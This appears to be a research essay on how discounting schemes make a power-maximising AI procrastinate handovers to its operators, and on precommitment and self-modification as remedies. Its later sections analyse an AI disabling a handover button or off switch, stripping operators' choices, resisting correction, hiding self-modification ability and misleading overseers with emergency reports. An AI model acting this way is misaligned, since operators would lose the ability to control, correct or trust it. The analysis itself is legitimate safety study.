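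If the personal factors are meant to reflect life expectancy, the designer can avoid the problem by putting deaths into the world model and using one discount factor for everyone. The AI's policy can then depend on who is alive. In the example with two people, it would plan from the start to help the second person at date 3 if they were still alive, and would follow through on that plan. Heitzig and Potham similarly propose adding to the world model a chance that the robot itself stops working, to discourage people from becoming too dependent on it.

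If the AI can influence a risk, the designer also has to put that risk in the world model. Because power scores are negative, treating the risk as a discount factor would reward the AI for increasing it. For example, a constant score of −0.25 per period adds up to −2.5 with a factor of 0.9 but only −0.5 with a factor of 0.5, which represents a higher risk of losing human control.

### Weights that come from people

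A designer might want the AI to weigh the future as people do. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) cites a large body of research in which people overweight near-term outcomes, and notes that people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones. Weights copied from human choices could therefore depend on how much is at stake as well as how far away the outcome is.

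Asking people to choose on behalf of others would not necessarily remove present bias. Jackson and Yariv tested this in a laboratory experiment in which tokens of three colours stood for three dates. Each participant had an assigned discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one 0.9 cents and a grey one 0.81 cents. Some participants acted as planners and chose for groups whose members had different factors. About three quarters of the planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. No one had to wait for anything, so impatience cannot explain the result. But the planners never reached a later date when they could change their minds, so the experiment measured the shape of their weights, not whether they would abandon their plans.

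Learning the weights from data can introduce the same bias. Jackson and Yariv warn that a researcher who fits one set of time preferences to a varied population may find a present bias even if every individual is time-consistent. An AI that learned a single weight function from many people's choices could make the same mistake.

Another possible motive is to protect people alive today from an AI that would sacrifice them for future generations. Present-biased weights do this poorly, because they also sharply reduce the weight on the same people's power from the next period on.

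The designer could instead give present people a weight of 1 and people not yet born a weight of 0.5. This can also lead to a reversal if "present" means alive when the AI replans. Suppose that at date 20 the AI can give the same benefit to either 10 people who were alive at date 0 or 15 who were born later. At date 0 it compares 10 with 7.5 and plans to help the 10. At date 20 it compares 10 with 15 and helps the 15. If the designer fixes the group by date of birth and uses the same exponential factor for everyone, the AI keeps to its plan, but people born after the cutoff count for half as much throughout their lives.

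### How language models trade sooner against later

A designer might also leave the weighting to a language model, for example by having it compare long-term plans. Researchers have begun to study how these models choose between sooner and later rewards, mostly by asking them about money.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. They report discount rates k below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. In the hyperbolic formula, with delays measured in days, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today at the human rate and at least $87 at the models' rate. Step-by-step reasoning made a version of the model with 4 billion parameters more present-biased and one with 8 billion more patient.

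A low k does not show that the models discount hyperbolically. Rios-Sialer and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the hyperbolic formula fits language models. If it does fit, a low k would make reversals less common but would not rule them out.

One experiment tested whether models take deadlines into account. In 960 investment prompts, a model chose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the six-month option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its answer depended mainly on the order of the options, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Among the 30 models tested, only the Claude models and large commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly in at least 95% of cases.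 The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used a similar set of choices between a smaller sum "today" and a later sum of about $25, $55 or $85, and measured how often each model chose to wait. When steered towards sadness, several models no longer consistently became more willing to wait as the terms improved.

Varying the delay in such questions can reveal the shape of a model's weights, but questions asked on a single day can't show whether the model would later abandon a plan. The answers also concern one-off sums of money, and a model can give them without having an objective that adds up outcomes over time, let alone one that adds up human power.

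For a designer using a language model as a source of weights, the unstable answers may be the more immediate problem. If the order of the options changes the weights, the AI could reverse its plan on the same day, before time inconsistency could have any effect. Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted Qwen3-4B's preferences by adding a vector to its internal activations, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. They argue that developers should control time preferences explicitly instead of leaving them to training. They tested single prompts and left longer tasks, in which a model would have to carry out its own earlier plan, for future work.

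## The naive planner, which ignores its own later changes of mind

A naive planner finds the policy that looks best today, takes only its first action, and replans from scratch in the next period. With exponential weights and fixed gains, replanning does no harm. With other weights, the AI can take the first steps of one plan after another and finish none of them. Lattimore and Hutter call this behaviour a mixed policy. They note that an agent will follow a mixed policy if it believes it is time-consistent, whether or not that belief is correct.

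The mistake lies in the search for the best policy. To value an action today, the AI has to work out what it will do afterwards. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write this as a recursion for an agent with hyperbolic weights:

value(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[value(s′, a′, d + 1)]

Here U(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, d is the distance from the present, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A naive agent assumes that it will choose a′ as if s′ were at distance d + 1, still counting from today. But once it reaches s′, that state is the present, and it counts from 0. A sophisticated agent uses 0 when it predicts a′, and this argument is the only difference between the two agents in the program.

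A designer could therefore build a naive planner without meaning to, by replacing the exponential weights in Heitzig and Potham's sum with hyperbolic ones and having the AI search for the best policy in every period.

### A handover that keeps slipping

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes a person who has to write a report on one of four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better every week, so the value of the missed film rises from 3 to 5, 8 and 13.

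The same numbers can apply to an AI that has to hand over a system to human operators in one of periods 1 to 4. During the handover, each user can attain two goals instead of four, which lowers the power score by 0.25 per person. The system has 12, 20, 32 and 52 users in periods 1 to 4, so a handover in those periods lowers the total score by 3, 5, 8 and 13 units respectively. The gain from period 5 onwards is the same whenever the handover happens.

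Suppose the AI has present-biased weights with β = ½ and δ = 1. The current period then has a weight of 1 and every later period a weight of ½. The gain always has the same weight, so the timing depends only on the costs. The table shows each option's weighted cost as the AI calculates it in successive periods.

| Date of evaluation | Hand over in 1 | In 2 | In 3 | In 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
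| 2 | – | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | – | – | 8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 13 |

In period 1, the AI plans to hand over in period 2, at a weighted cost of 2.5 instead of 3. When period 2 arrives, the cost of 5 counts in full and waiting until period 3 has a lower weighted cost, so the AI postpones. In period 3 it postpones again for the same reason. In period 4 it must hand over, at a cost of 13, although it ranked that option last in periods 1 and 2. With β = 1, it would have handed over in period 1 at a cost of 3.

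Hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + t) lead to the same sequence of postponements. In this example, a weaker bias, with β at least 0.6, would prevent it. The AI would hand over in period 1, because 5β would be at least 3.

When the gain comes first, a naive planner can instead act too soon. Suppose the AI has a fuel reserve that would raise the power score by 3, 5, 8 or 13 units if used in period 1, 2, 3 or 4. With β = ½, it waits in the first two periods because it expects to wait for the 13. In period 3, the 8 units count in full and the 13 only as 6.5, so it uses the fuel one period too soon and people lose 5 units. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a small bias can't do a naive planner much harm in cases like this. The AI uses the fuel early only if the immediate gain is at least β times the best later one, so it forgoes at most a fraction 1 − β of the best gain.

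The greater danger is with actions that reduce people's power now and increase it later, such as handovers, upgrades and repairs.

### How large the loss can get

When costs come before benefits, the effects of many small postponements can add up. Suppose β is 0.95 and the cost of the handover starts at 3 and rises by 4% per period. The naive planner always slightly prefers to wait one more period, since the discounted cost of handing over next period is 0.95 × 1.04 = 0.988 times the cost of doing it now. After 38 postponements, the cost has passed 13.

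O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a general version of this. They cap the cost and the gain at some number X and measure the loss with equal weights on all periods. For any β below 1, however close to 1, a naive planner can lose almost 2X. It does so by passing up an opportunity with almost no cost and a gain of nearly X, and ending up with one that has a cost of nearly X and almost no gain.

Without a deadline, the delay may never end. Lattimore and Hutter's agent with the two-step window earns nothing, although it could have collected a reward of 1/2 at the first step.

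Present-biased weights can have the same effect when the gain from acting stays constant. Suppose there are 100 periods, and an optional handover costs 3 units in the period when it happens and raises the power score by 1 in every later period. With β = ½ and δ = 1, handing over in period 1 is worth −3 + 49.5 = 46.5, and handing over in period 2 is worth −1.5 + 49 = 47.5, so the AI waits. In every later period, waiting one more period still looks better by 1 unit. When only a few periods remain, the AI decides the handover is no longer worth its cost. People lose the 96 units they would have gained if it had handed over at the start.

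Lattimore and Hutter's bound on the loss under nearly consistent weights is their Theorem 15. For rewards between 0 and 1, it says:

V₁(best plan) − V₁(mixed policy) ≤ ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t)

V₁ is the value of a policy under the first date's weights. D(j, k) is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights the agent uses at dates j and k, taken over all the dates that still lie ahead at both. The date t is the first at which the original best plan has at most ε of its expected value left to collect. Applying the theorem to human power requires shifting and rescaling the power scores to lie between 0 and 1, so there must be a worst possible score.

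Multiplying each date's weights by a constant before comparing them also changes D but not the agent's choices. For present-biased weights, some choice of constants makes two successive lists differ only at the date about to become the present. As ε shrinks to zero, the bound then becomes (1 − β)δ/(1 − δ). With β = 0.95 and δ = 0.9, the AI can lose at most 0.45 out of a highest possible value of 9.55, or about 5%. With β = 0.5, the bound is 4.5 out of 5.5, which rules out very little.

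This calculation also shows why the theorem is consistent with O'Donoghue and Rabin's result. They set δ to 1, so later periods do not lose weight, and each additional period adds another 1 − β to the bound. With enough periods, the bound allows a large loss even when the bias is tiny.

Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent whose loss comes close to the maximum that the theorem allows. The agent gives no weight to the current step and equal weight to all later ones up to a final date. It can start a steady stream of rewards at any step, and the rewards are slightly higher if it starts later, so it keeps putting off the start until there is time for only one reward.

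### A test with a tree-search agent

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several weight functions in an early simulation. The agent knew exactly how its small artificial world worked, so false beliefs could not explain its choices. It planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible sequences of actions instead of checking all of them. At each step, it could take 4 points or continue along a six-step route that gave 1,000 points at the end and nothing before then. Over 200 steps, an agent that always followed the route scored 33,000 points, and one that always took the small reward scored 792.

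Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier. They found no such actions with exponential weights or with weights that depended on the agent's age, which are consistent in theory. With the age-dependent weights, the agent took only the small reward for about 100 steps, then became more far-sighted and ended up with 15,412 points.

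Lamont and colleagues tried eleven hyperbolic settings, and only κ = 1.8 produced inconsistent actions (κ is the constant k in the hyperbolic formula). At each of the 200 steps, the agent planned to take the small reward once more and then start on the route. The agent, which they describe as "eternally procrastinating," never started and earned 792 points.

But the details don't fit their formula. The agent became more far-sighted at higher values of κ, which should have made it less so. At κ = 1.8, the formula gives a value of 100 points for starting at once and about 89 for taking 4 points first and starting one step later, so an exact planner would have started immediately. If the large reward had been 200 points instead of 1,000, starting at once would have been worth 20 and starting one step later about 20.9, and the agent would have postponed forever. Hyperbolic weights can therefore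 trap a planner in this loop, but the published settings don't explain why this agent was trapped.

### Forecasts that people plan around

If the operators ask the AI in period 1 when it will hand over the system, it will say period 2. If they ask again in period 2, it will say period 3. Both answers match its plan at the time, so training the AI to report its plans honestly would not correct them.

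People who rely on these forecasts lose power in addition to the loss from the handover itself. Suppose eight operators keep the announced period free, so each can attain only two goals in that period instead of four. They lose 2 units of power in period 2 and another 2 in period 3, and neither loss brings any benefit. If the operators had instead dismantled a backup system in time for the promised handover, people might have had neither system to fall back on.

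The AI does not necessarily learn from its broken forecasts. It predicts its later choices by optimising with its current weights and never consults its record. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider whether people would eventually notice that they procrastinate, and suspect that many would still be too optimistic about their current project. Operators who know the AI's weights can forecast its choices better than it can, because they can go through the table row by row and see that the handover will happen in period 4.

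The false forecast can also distort the AI's measurement of human power, since people's current capabilities depend on what the AI will do later. Suppose a person can attain four goals now and could attain four more one period later if the AI handed over the system. With γ_h = 0.9 and ζ = 2, an AI that expects to hand it over calculates the person's power as log₂(4 + 4 × 0.81), about 2.9 bits. If the AI keeps postponing, the person has only 2 bits. If the AI reported the higher figure to its overseers, it would overstate the person's power as its own objective measures it.

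Dividing a handover into stages can make things worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, find that a naive person may start a project and never complete it when the later stages cost more. Suppose training the operators costs 1 unit, transferring control costs 6, and the completed handover raises the power score by 2 in every later period, with many periods left, β = ½ and δ = 1. Delaying the training by one period would save ½ in weighted cost but lose 1 in weighted gains, so the AI trains the operators at once. Delaying the transfer saves 3 and loses 1, so the AI keeps putting it off. People bear the cost of the training and get nothing in return. An observer who expected the transfer because the training was complete would be wrong.

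### Telling naive from sophisticated planning

A naive planner is easier to tell from a sophisticated one if an observer can read the AI's plans as well as see its actions. The observer can then compare each plan with what the AI does next, as Lamont and colleagues did. If nothing unexpected has happened, a sophisticated planner will follow its plan, but a naive planner may not.

Evans and colleagues studied this problem to learn people's preferences from their choices. In their grid of streets, a person prefers a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, but finds the doughnuts tempting when they are close. The shortest route to the café leads past the shop. A naive person takes this route and gives in on the way, while a sophisticated person takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

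An AI delivering supplies might behave in the same way. The supplies might do more good in a distant town, but the best road there might pass a nearer one. A naive AI would take that road, planning to reach the distant town, but would unload at the nearer one. A long detour that avoids the nearer town would suggest sophisticated planning.

Either route could have other explanations. The person might not know about a closer doughnut shop, might prefer the second shop to the first, might be heading for a noodle shop that has closed, or might choose erratically. Evans and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference to estimate the person's preferences, beliefs, discount rate, randomness and type of planning together.

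They compared the model's results with human judgments. When 120 participants knew that the person had accurate beliefs and had already seen the person choose the café twice, they rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the most plausible explanation. Without that background, both the model and a second group of participants rated false beliefs or different preferences as more plausible explanations than time inconsistency. Temptation explains the choice only if the café is better for the person than the doughnut shop, but not by enough to make them resist.

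More observations help, though not always by much. In a third experiment, the person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, and the café trip followed the detour. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of participants agreed. An observer who only counted choices would have concluded that the person preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues used small, artificial examples, and they compared their model with human judgments instead of testing it on people whose preferences they knew.

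An observer can detect time inconsistency from some choices without knowing the planner's weights. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, which also works for a handover, acting in period 1 brings no immediate loss and a later gain of 1. Acting in period 2 brings an immediate loss of 5 and a later gain of 8, and acting in period 3 brings a loss of 1 and no gain. With β = ½, a naive planner waits for period 2, then finds the immediate loss too large and acts in period 3. No time-consistent planner would choose period 3 when period 1 was available, whatever its weights. But sophisticated planners can also choose an option that is worse in every respect than another, so the observer needs a further test to tell whether the planner is naive or sophisticated.

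Freeman (2021), in *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation*, proposes a test to distinguish naive from sophisticated agents. The observer adds an opportunity to complete a task and checks whether the agent completes it at a different time without using the new opportunity. Only a naive agent can respond by acting later, and only a sophisticated one by acting earlier. A time-consistent agent would not change its timing.

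In the handover example, suppose the operators are away in period 2, so the AI can hand over only in periods 1, 3 or 4. In period 1, the weighted costs of these options are 3, 4 and 6.5, so it hands over at once. If the operators are available in period 2, the AI plans to wait until then, postpones again when period 2 arrives, and hands over in period 4. Adding the period 2 option, which the AI never uses, raises the cost from 3 to 13. A naive planner assumes that it will later choose whatever seems best today, so an extra chance to hand over later can only make waiting look better. Giving such an AI more choice about when to hand over can therefore delay the handover.

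This test may be easier to run on an AI than on a person, because testers can return the AI to the same starting state and change only the options. If the AI randomises its choices, as Heitzig and Potham's robot does, testers would need many runs to tell a shift in timing from chance.

Tests based on how an AI spreads a resource over time are less reliable. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, identify cases in which naive and sophisticated planners behave identically, and just as a planner with unchanging preferences would. One case is logarithmic utility. Suppose the power score rises with the logarithm of the fuel used in each period, and a naive AI has 60 units for three periods. With β = ½ and δ = 1, it uses 30 units in the first period and plans to use 15 in each of the other two. In the second period, it revises the plan and uses 20, leaving 10 for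 the last. A sophisticated planner would also use 30, 20 and 10, as would a consistent planner with fixed calendar weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓.

The naive and sophisticated planners differ only slightly under the power score from the earlier examples, where ξ and η are both 1. If the number of goals a person can attain is proportional to the fuel, the naive planner uses 41.4% of the fuel in the first period and the sophisticated planner uses 41.1%.

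## Precommitment, which binds later decisions to today's plan

An AI that expects to postpone a handover can precommit by taking an irrevocable step that removes its other options, or by setting itself a penalty for departing from the plan. Strotz's paper opens with lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz used a milder form of precommitment himself, taking his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine and giving up interest he could have used.

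### Irrevocable acts and penalties

An AI can remove its own options, for example by arranging for its control of a system to expire in period 1. It can delegate the handover to a fixed program that runs on the set date, whatever the AI then prefers. Or it can change its own objective so that it still wants to follow the plan when the date arrives. All of these need a mechanism that still works at the later date, unlike resolute choice, in which an agent keeps to a plan simply because it adopted it.

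Heitzig and Potham suggest a world model in which the robot can choose only among the actions that its earlier commitments permit. States with different commitment histories count as different states.

A penalty leaves every option open but makes some less attractive. In period 1 of the handover example, the AI with β = ½ compares a harm of 3 from handing over at once with a weighted harm of 2.5 from waiting until period 2. A penalty for waiting of slightly more than 0.5 units in period 1 would make it hand over at once. A later penalty would have to exceed 1 unit, because the AI gives later periods half the weight. A penalty of 0.4 in period 1 would only add to the harm, because the AI would still wait.

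The AI's objective counts only human power, so only a loss of human power can work as a penalty. The AI might arrange for a service to shut down if it misses the handover date. Nobody loses anything if it hands over on time, but if it is late, people lose power through both the delay and the shutdown.

### The price of a commitment

At period 0, all four possible handovers lie ahead, so the AI gives each loss a weight of ½. The weighted losses for periods 1 to 4 are 1.5, 2.5, 4 and 6.5. If the AI binds itself now, it commits to period 1, and people lose 3 units. If it can bind itself only in period 1, the loss from handing over immediately counts in full, as 3, while the loss from waiting until period 2 counts as 2.5. It therefore commits to period 2, and people lose 5 units.

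A sophisticated planner would hand over in period 2 even without a commitment, because by then it foresees that further waiting would last until period 4. At period 0, it therefore expects a weighted loss of 2.5 without the binding device and 1.5 with it. To get the device, it would accept a loss of up to 1 unit, which is the loss when four users can attain two goals instead of four for one period. A naive planner would accept no loss to get the device, because it expects to hand over in period 1 anyway, even though the device would reduce its users' loss from 13 units to 3.

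Present bias also affects how large a loss the sophisticated planner will accept to bind itself. Binding saves people 2 units, but the AI would turn down a device that caused a loss of 1.5 units in period 0, because that loss is immediate. If the loss came in period 1 instead, the AI would accept up to 2 units. Strotz noticed the same pattern in the US Army's practice of giving volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted. The furlough attracted people who wanted the security of the army, but not right away.

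The naive planner already plans at period 0 to hand over in period 1, so it is indifferent to a device that binds it to that plan and has no downside for it. Operators can take advantage of this indifference by binding the planner at period 0, because once period 1 arrives, it would rather wait.

Strotz thought that precommitment is uncommon, even though it can reduce losses this much, because of risk and uncertainty, since people will also give something up to keep their options open. Suppose an emergency might bring 80 users onto the system in period 1, which would raise the loss from a handover in that period from 3 units to 20. The table shows what people lose under a sophisticated planner with different commitments.

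| Commitment made at period 0 | No emergency | Emergency in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Hand over in period 1, irrevocably | 3 | 20 |
| Penalty of 0.6 for missing period 1 | 3 | 5.6 |
| Hand over in period 1 unless there is an emergency | 3 | 5 |

The irrevocable commitment is better than no commitment only if the chance of an emergency is below about 12%. The penalty is better than no commitment up to about 77%, because the AI can accept the penalty and wait. A commitment with an exception does best, but someone has to think of the exception in advance.

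### Rewriting the weights

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can edit its own utility function. It starts with hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + t) and replaces them with

1/(1 + t + m)

where t is still the distance from the present and m is the number of periods since the change. The change turns its hyperbolic weights into calendar weights, which satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 13. If the AI in the fuel example makes this change at date 0, it waits until date 12 as planned.

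Miller and Yampolskiy argue that such an AGI cannot be content with what its later self would choose, because its utility function already sets how it weighs future dates. If it accepted the later weighting, that would be its weighting now. The AI therefore has a reason to bind itself, but it would give up only a limited amount to do so, at most 1 unit in the handover example.

If the AI's weights are present-biased, the result depends on when it fixes them. If it fixes them in period 0, periods 1 to 4 all keep a weight of ½, and it hands over in period 1. If it fixes them in period 1, that period keeps a weight of 1 and later periods keep ½, so it hands over in period 2. Fixing the weights makes the AI consistent but preserves whatever bias it has at that moment.

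Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why an AGI might not rewrite its weights. Its creators may have locked the utility function, or the AGI may be hiding its ability to change itself until people can no longer stop it. It might instead reduce its later self's intelligence, resources or information. The later self would then know that a more capable planner had made the plan, and might follow it for fear of making a worse decision. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that this fails if the later self faces too many situations for the earlier one to foresee. People who rely on the AI would also get a system that is more predictable but less capable.

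The new weights also need a reliable clock. Miller and Yampolskiy discuss a later self that changes its elapsed time by travelling close to the speed of light or near a black hole. More simply, an AI able to reset m to 0 could restore its original weights.

### When an agent would choose to change itself

Whether an AI would make such a change depends on how it evaluates its own future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analyse agents that can replace their policy or their utility function at any step. They distinguish three designs:

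- A hedonistic agent judges future events by the utility function it will have then. It gains by switching to a function that gives every outcome the highest possible utility (Theorem 14).
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts its future as if it would keep its current policy whatever it changes. It is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident (Theorem 15).
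- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would act. It makes only those changes that leave its behaviour optimal by its original standard (Theorem 16).

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, but a realistic one would not, because its later self would then no longer care about winning and would play worse.

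Bill Hibbard's earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), likewise concludes that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function or its temporal discount, whereas Miller and Yampolskiy's AGI wants to make such a change. The conclusions differ because of how the future is weighted. Everitt and colleagues assume one constant discount factor, so if the agent leaves itself unmodified, its later evaluations agree with its first.

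If the weights shift with the present, an agent that does not modify itself will depart from its plan. At period 0, a realistic agent with β = ½ foresees that it will hand over in period 2 if it keeps its present-biased weights, and in period 1 if it fixes them now. Theorem 16 does not cover this case, but its reasoning favours fixing the weights once, after which they are consistent and should be kept. That reasoning usually implies that an AI will preserve its objective, but here it implies that the AI will first alter it.

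The naive planner is closer to the ignorant agent. The planner overlooks how its weights on future human power will shift, and the ignorant agent overlooks the effects of self-modification. Both expect to keep following their current policy, so neither sees any value in binding itself.

These results describe ideal agents. Everitt and colleagues deliberately overstate the agent's abilities by assuming it can make any change at any time and knows what each change will do. An AI that could only guess at the effects of editing its weights would have to compare the 1 unit it might gain in the handover with the risk of breaking something else.

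### Commitments that help people plan

An AI with consistent weights has no need to restrain its later self, but it may still gain from a commitment if people plan around its behaviour. Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 9 concerns a robot that can bind itself at the start to any policy that does not randomise. It assumes that the robot always takes the best action and faces one perfectly rational person, who gives some probability to every action the robot has not ruled out. It also assumes that her possible goals do not depend on whether the robot commits. According to the proposition, it is then optimal for the robot to commit to the policy it would have followed anyway.

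The proof compares the situation with and without this commitment:

1. The robot behaves in the same way in both cases, so any strategy of the person's works equally well in both.
2. With the commitment, she knows what the robot will do and can pick the best strategy for each goal. Her capability for every goal is therefore at least as high as before.
3. Individual, aggregate and long-term power all increase with capability, so the robot's objective is at least as high too.

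Suppose the robot will bring tools to the north room, where the person could use them to attain any of four goals. She has to choose a room before she sees the robot, and she thinks it is equally likely to go to the north or the south room. Her chance of attaining whichever goal she has is therefore ½, so with ζ = 2 she has 0 bits of power, ignoring the discount for delay. If the robot commits to the north room, she goes there and has 2 bits.

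The proposition also implies that no other commitment would be better, but the proof of this seems to have a gap. Step 1 requires the robot to behave the same way in both cases, and it would not if it committed to a different policy. Suppose the person expects the robot to go north, and tools in the south room would let her attain two further goals besides the original four. Without a commitment, she goes south only if she has one of the two further goals. The robot then does better by going north, where she can attain four goals, than by going south, where she would attain only two. But if the robot committed to the south room, she would go there whatever her goal and could attain all six. Even a robot with exponential weights can therefore gain by committing to something it would not otherwise do.

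The robot commits because the person would otherwise act differently, whereas Strotz's agent commits because its own later self would. A naive planner sees no need at period 0 to restrain itself, but it may commit for the robot's reason, promising a handover in period 1 so that the operators can prepare. If that commitment is binding, it also prevents the planner from later postponing the handover.

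Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot usually can't communicate every detail of a complicated policy. As an alternative, they describe a set of buttons labelled with policies, where the person presses a button to commit the robot to that policy. In another example, the robot commits to carrying out an order once the person has confirmed it a certain number of times. If the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and γ_h is 0.99, the robot does best to ask for confirmation once.

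A handover button would let the operators decide when the handover happens. In period 0, a sophisticated AI would want the operators to have the button if it expected them to press it in period 1. In period 1, however, it would prefer to disable the button and delay the handover until period 2. The button therefore helps only if the AI cannot disable it. The same problem arises with an off switch.

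### Whether the earlier evaluation should rule

Binding an AI to its earlier plan lets its earlier evaluation override its later one. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, object that Strotz's model does not justify this. They describe a man who at three in the afternoon wants fish for dinner, but at dinner time prefers meat. Knowing that he will change his mind, he has reason to buy fish only if his afternoon preference is in some sense the right one. They contrast him with a man who always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the food. Phoning in his order in the afternoon makes sense because it corrects a bias he recognises in himself.

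Strotz was unsure whose wishes should count. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest controls an estate and dies within the year, leaving the next eldest in charge. The current head can tie up the estate in an irrevocable trust, but an outsider has no obvious reason to side with him rather than his successors. In practice, Strotz would let people bind themselves if the commitment began a couple of years later. He worried about choices that bring an immediate gain and a later loss. Shefrin and Thaler find this sensible but call it a value judgment that his model does not support. They add that the model would be complete if the person shared that judgment.

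With human power, one can judge the two evaluations by how they treat the people affected. At period 0, the AI gives the users in periods 1 to 4 equal weight, so it ranks the dates by how much power people would lose on each. In period 1, it gives current users twice the weight of later ones, only because it is deciding then. The earlier evaluation should take precedence here because it treats the users alike.

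With other weights, the earlier evaluation can be the worse one. With the moving window, binding the AI at date 5 in the fuel example would lock in the smaller benefit. With separate discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, binding it at date 0 would commit it to helping the first person at date 3, even though the second would gain twice as much. A designer who lets an AI bind itself therefore has to check how its weights treat people at the time of binding.

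### Binding the AI without binding people

Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast and ordered them to ignore his pleas for release, so his plan restricted them as well as him. An AI that wants its commitment to hold has a similar reason to restrict anyone who could release it from that commitment.

Suppose eight operators can postpone the handover, and the AI foresees at period 0 that in period 1 it will persuade them to wait until period 2. It could take away their ability to postpone, which would leave each of them with three attainable goals instead of four in period 1. This would lower the power score by about 0.08 per operator, or 0.67 in total, and the weighted loss at period 0 would be 0.33. Securing the commitment is worth 1 unit, so the AI would remove the operators' choice even though its objective counts their loss.

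Rewriting the objective can also make it harder for people to correct the AI. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist if its designers misspecify the original utility function and later try to change it. An AI that had fixed the wrong weights would have the same reason to resist correction.

Strotz asked whether a man should be allowed to sell himself into bondage for an immediate gain, and noted that the common law generally refuses to enforce many such contracts. He compared this to whether a body politic should be allowed to vote itself into a dictatorship. The operators would lose their choice through a commitment the AI made, whereas the man in Strotz's example at least makes the contract himself.

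A commitment can instead bind the AI while leaving people free to cancel it. If the emergency brings 80 users onto the system in period 1, the operators can release the AI, which then hands over in period 2. People lose 5 units instead of 20. The commitment with an exception gives the same result, but it requires someone to foresee the emergency, and this one doesn't. It works only if the operators can tell a good reason for delay from a bad one.

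The right to cancel also gives the AI a reason to lobby for postponement. In period 1, a postponement is worth 0.5 weighted units to it. If the operators keep agreeing and the AI is naive, another postponement is worth 1 unit in period 2 and 1.5 in period 3.

As a safeguard, the operators could keep the power to cancel at any time but consider the AI's requests for a delay only if it makes them at least one period ahead. At period 0 the AI does not prefer a delay, because it ranks period 1 first. This follows Strotz's idea of trusting choices about dates that are not yet close. The AI would still have to report an emergency in period 1 so that the operators could decide what to do, and it could use that report to mislead them.

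## The sophisticated planner, which predicts its later choices

An AI that cannot bind its later decisions can still predict and plan around them. A sophisticated planner treats the AI at each date as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses only its own date's action, but judges everything that follows by that date's weights.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps. At step 1, the agent weights the rewards of steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights the rewards of steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. The agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1, which it then values at 8, or take a reward of 1 and move on. If it moves on, it chooses at step 2 between a quick reward of 3 at that step and a slower pair of rewards, 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1, the agent would prefer to move on and take the slower pair, for a total value of 9. But it predicts that at step 2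 it will choose the quick reward, because it will value that at 9 and the slower pair at 6. Moving on would then be worth only 5 to it at step 1, so it takes the 4.

This method is backward induction. The AI works out what it will do at the last date, then what it will do one date earlier given that choice, and so on back to the present. With present-biased weights, it chooses the action a in state s that maximises

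U(s, a) + βδ E[W(s′)]

where U is the power score of the current period and s′ is the next state. W is the value that earlier players give to a state:

W(s) = U(s, a*) + δ E[W(s′)]

Here a* is the action the AI will choose in s, which may not be the one earlier players would prefer. The second formula leaves out β because s and s′ both lie in the future for an earlier player, so β reduces them equally. A designer who put βδ in both formulas would get exponential weights with a factor of βδ. With β = ½ and δ = 1, that AI would keep to its plans, but it would plan to wait until period 4 for the handover.

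Hyperbolic weights require more bookkeeping because the AI weighs the same future differently at each earlier date. It has to store the expected power score of every later date and add up these scores again for each player.

The table shows the handover problem solved backward from the last period, with losses of 3, 5, 8 and 13 units, β = ½ and δ = 1.

| Period | Loss if it hands over now | Weighted loss if it waits | Choice | What people then lose |
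|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | – | Hand over | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | Wait | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | Hand over | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | Wait | 5 |

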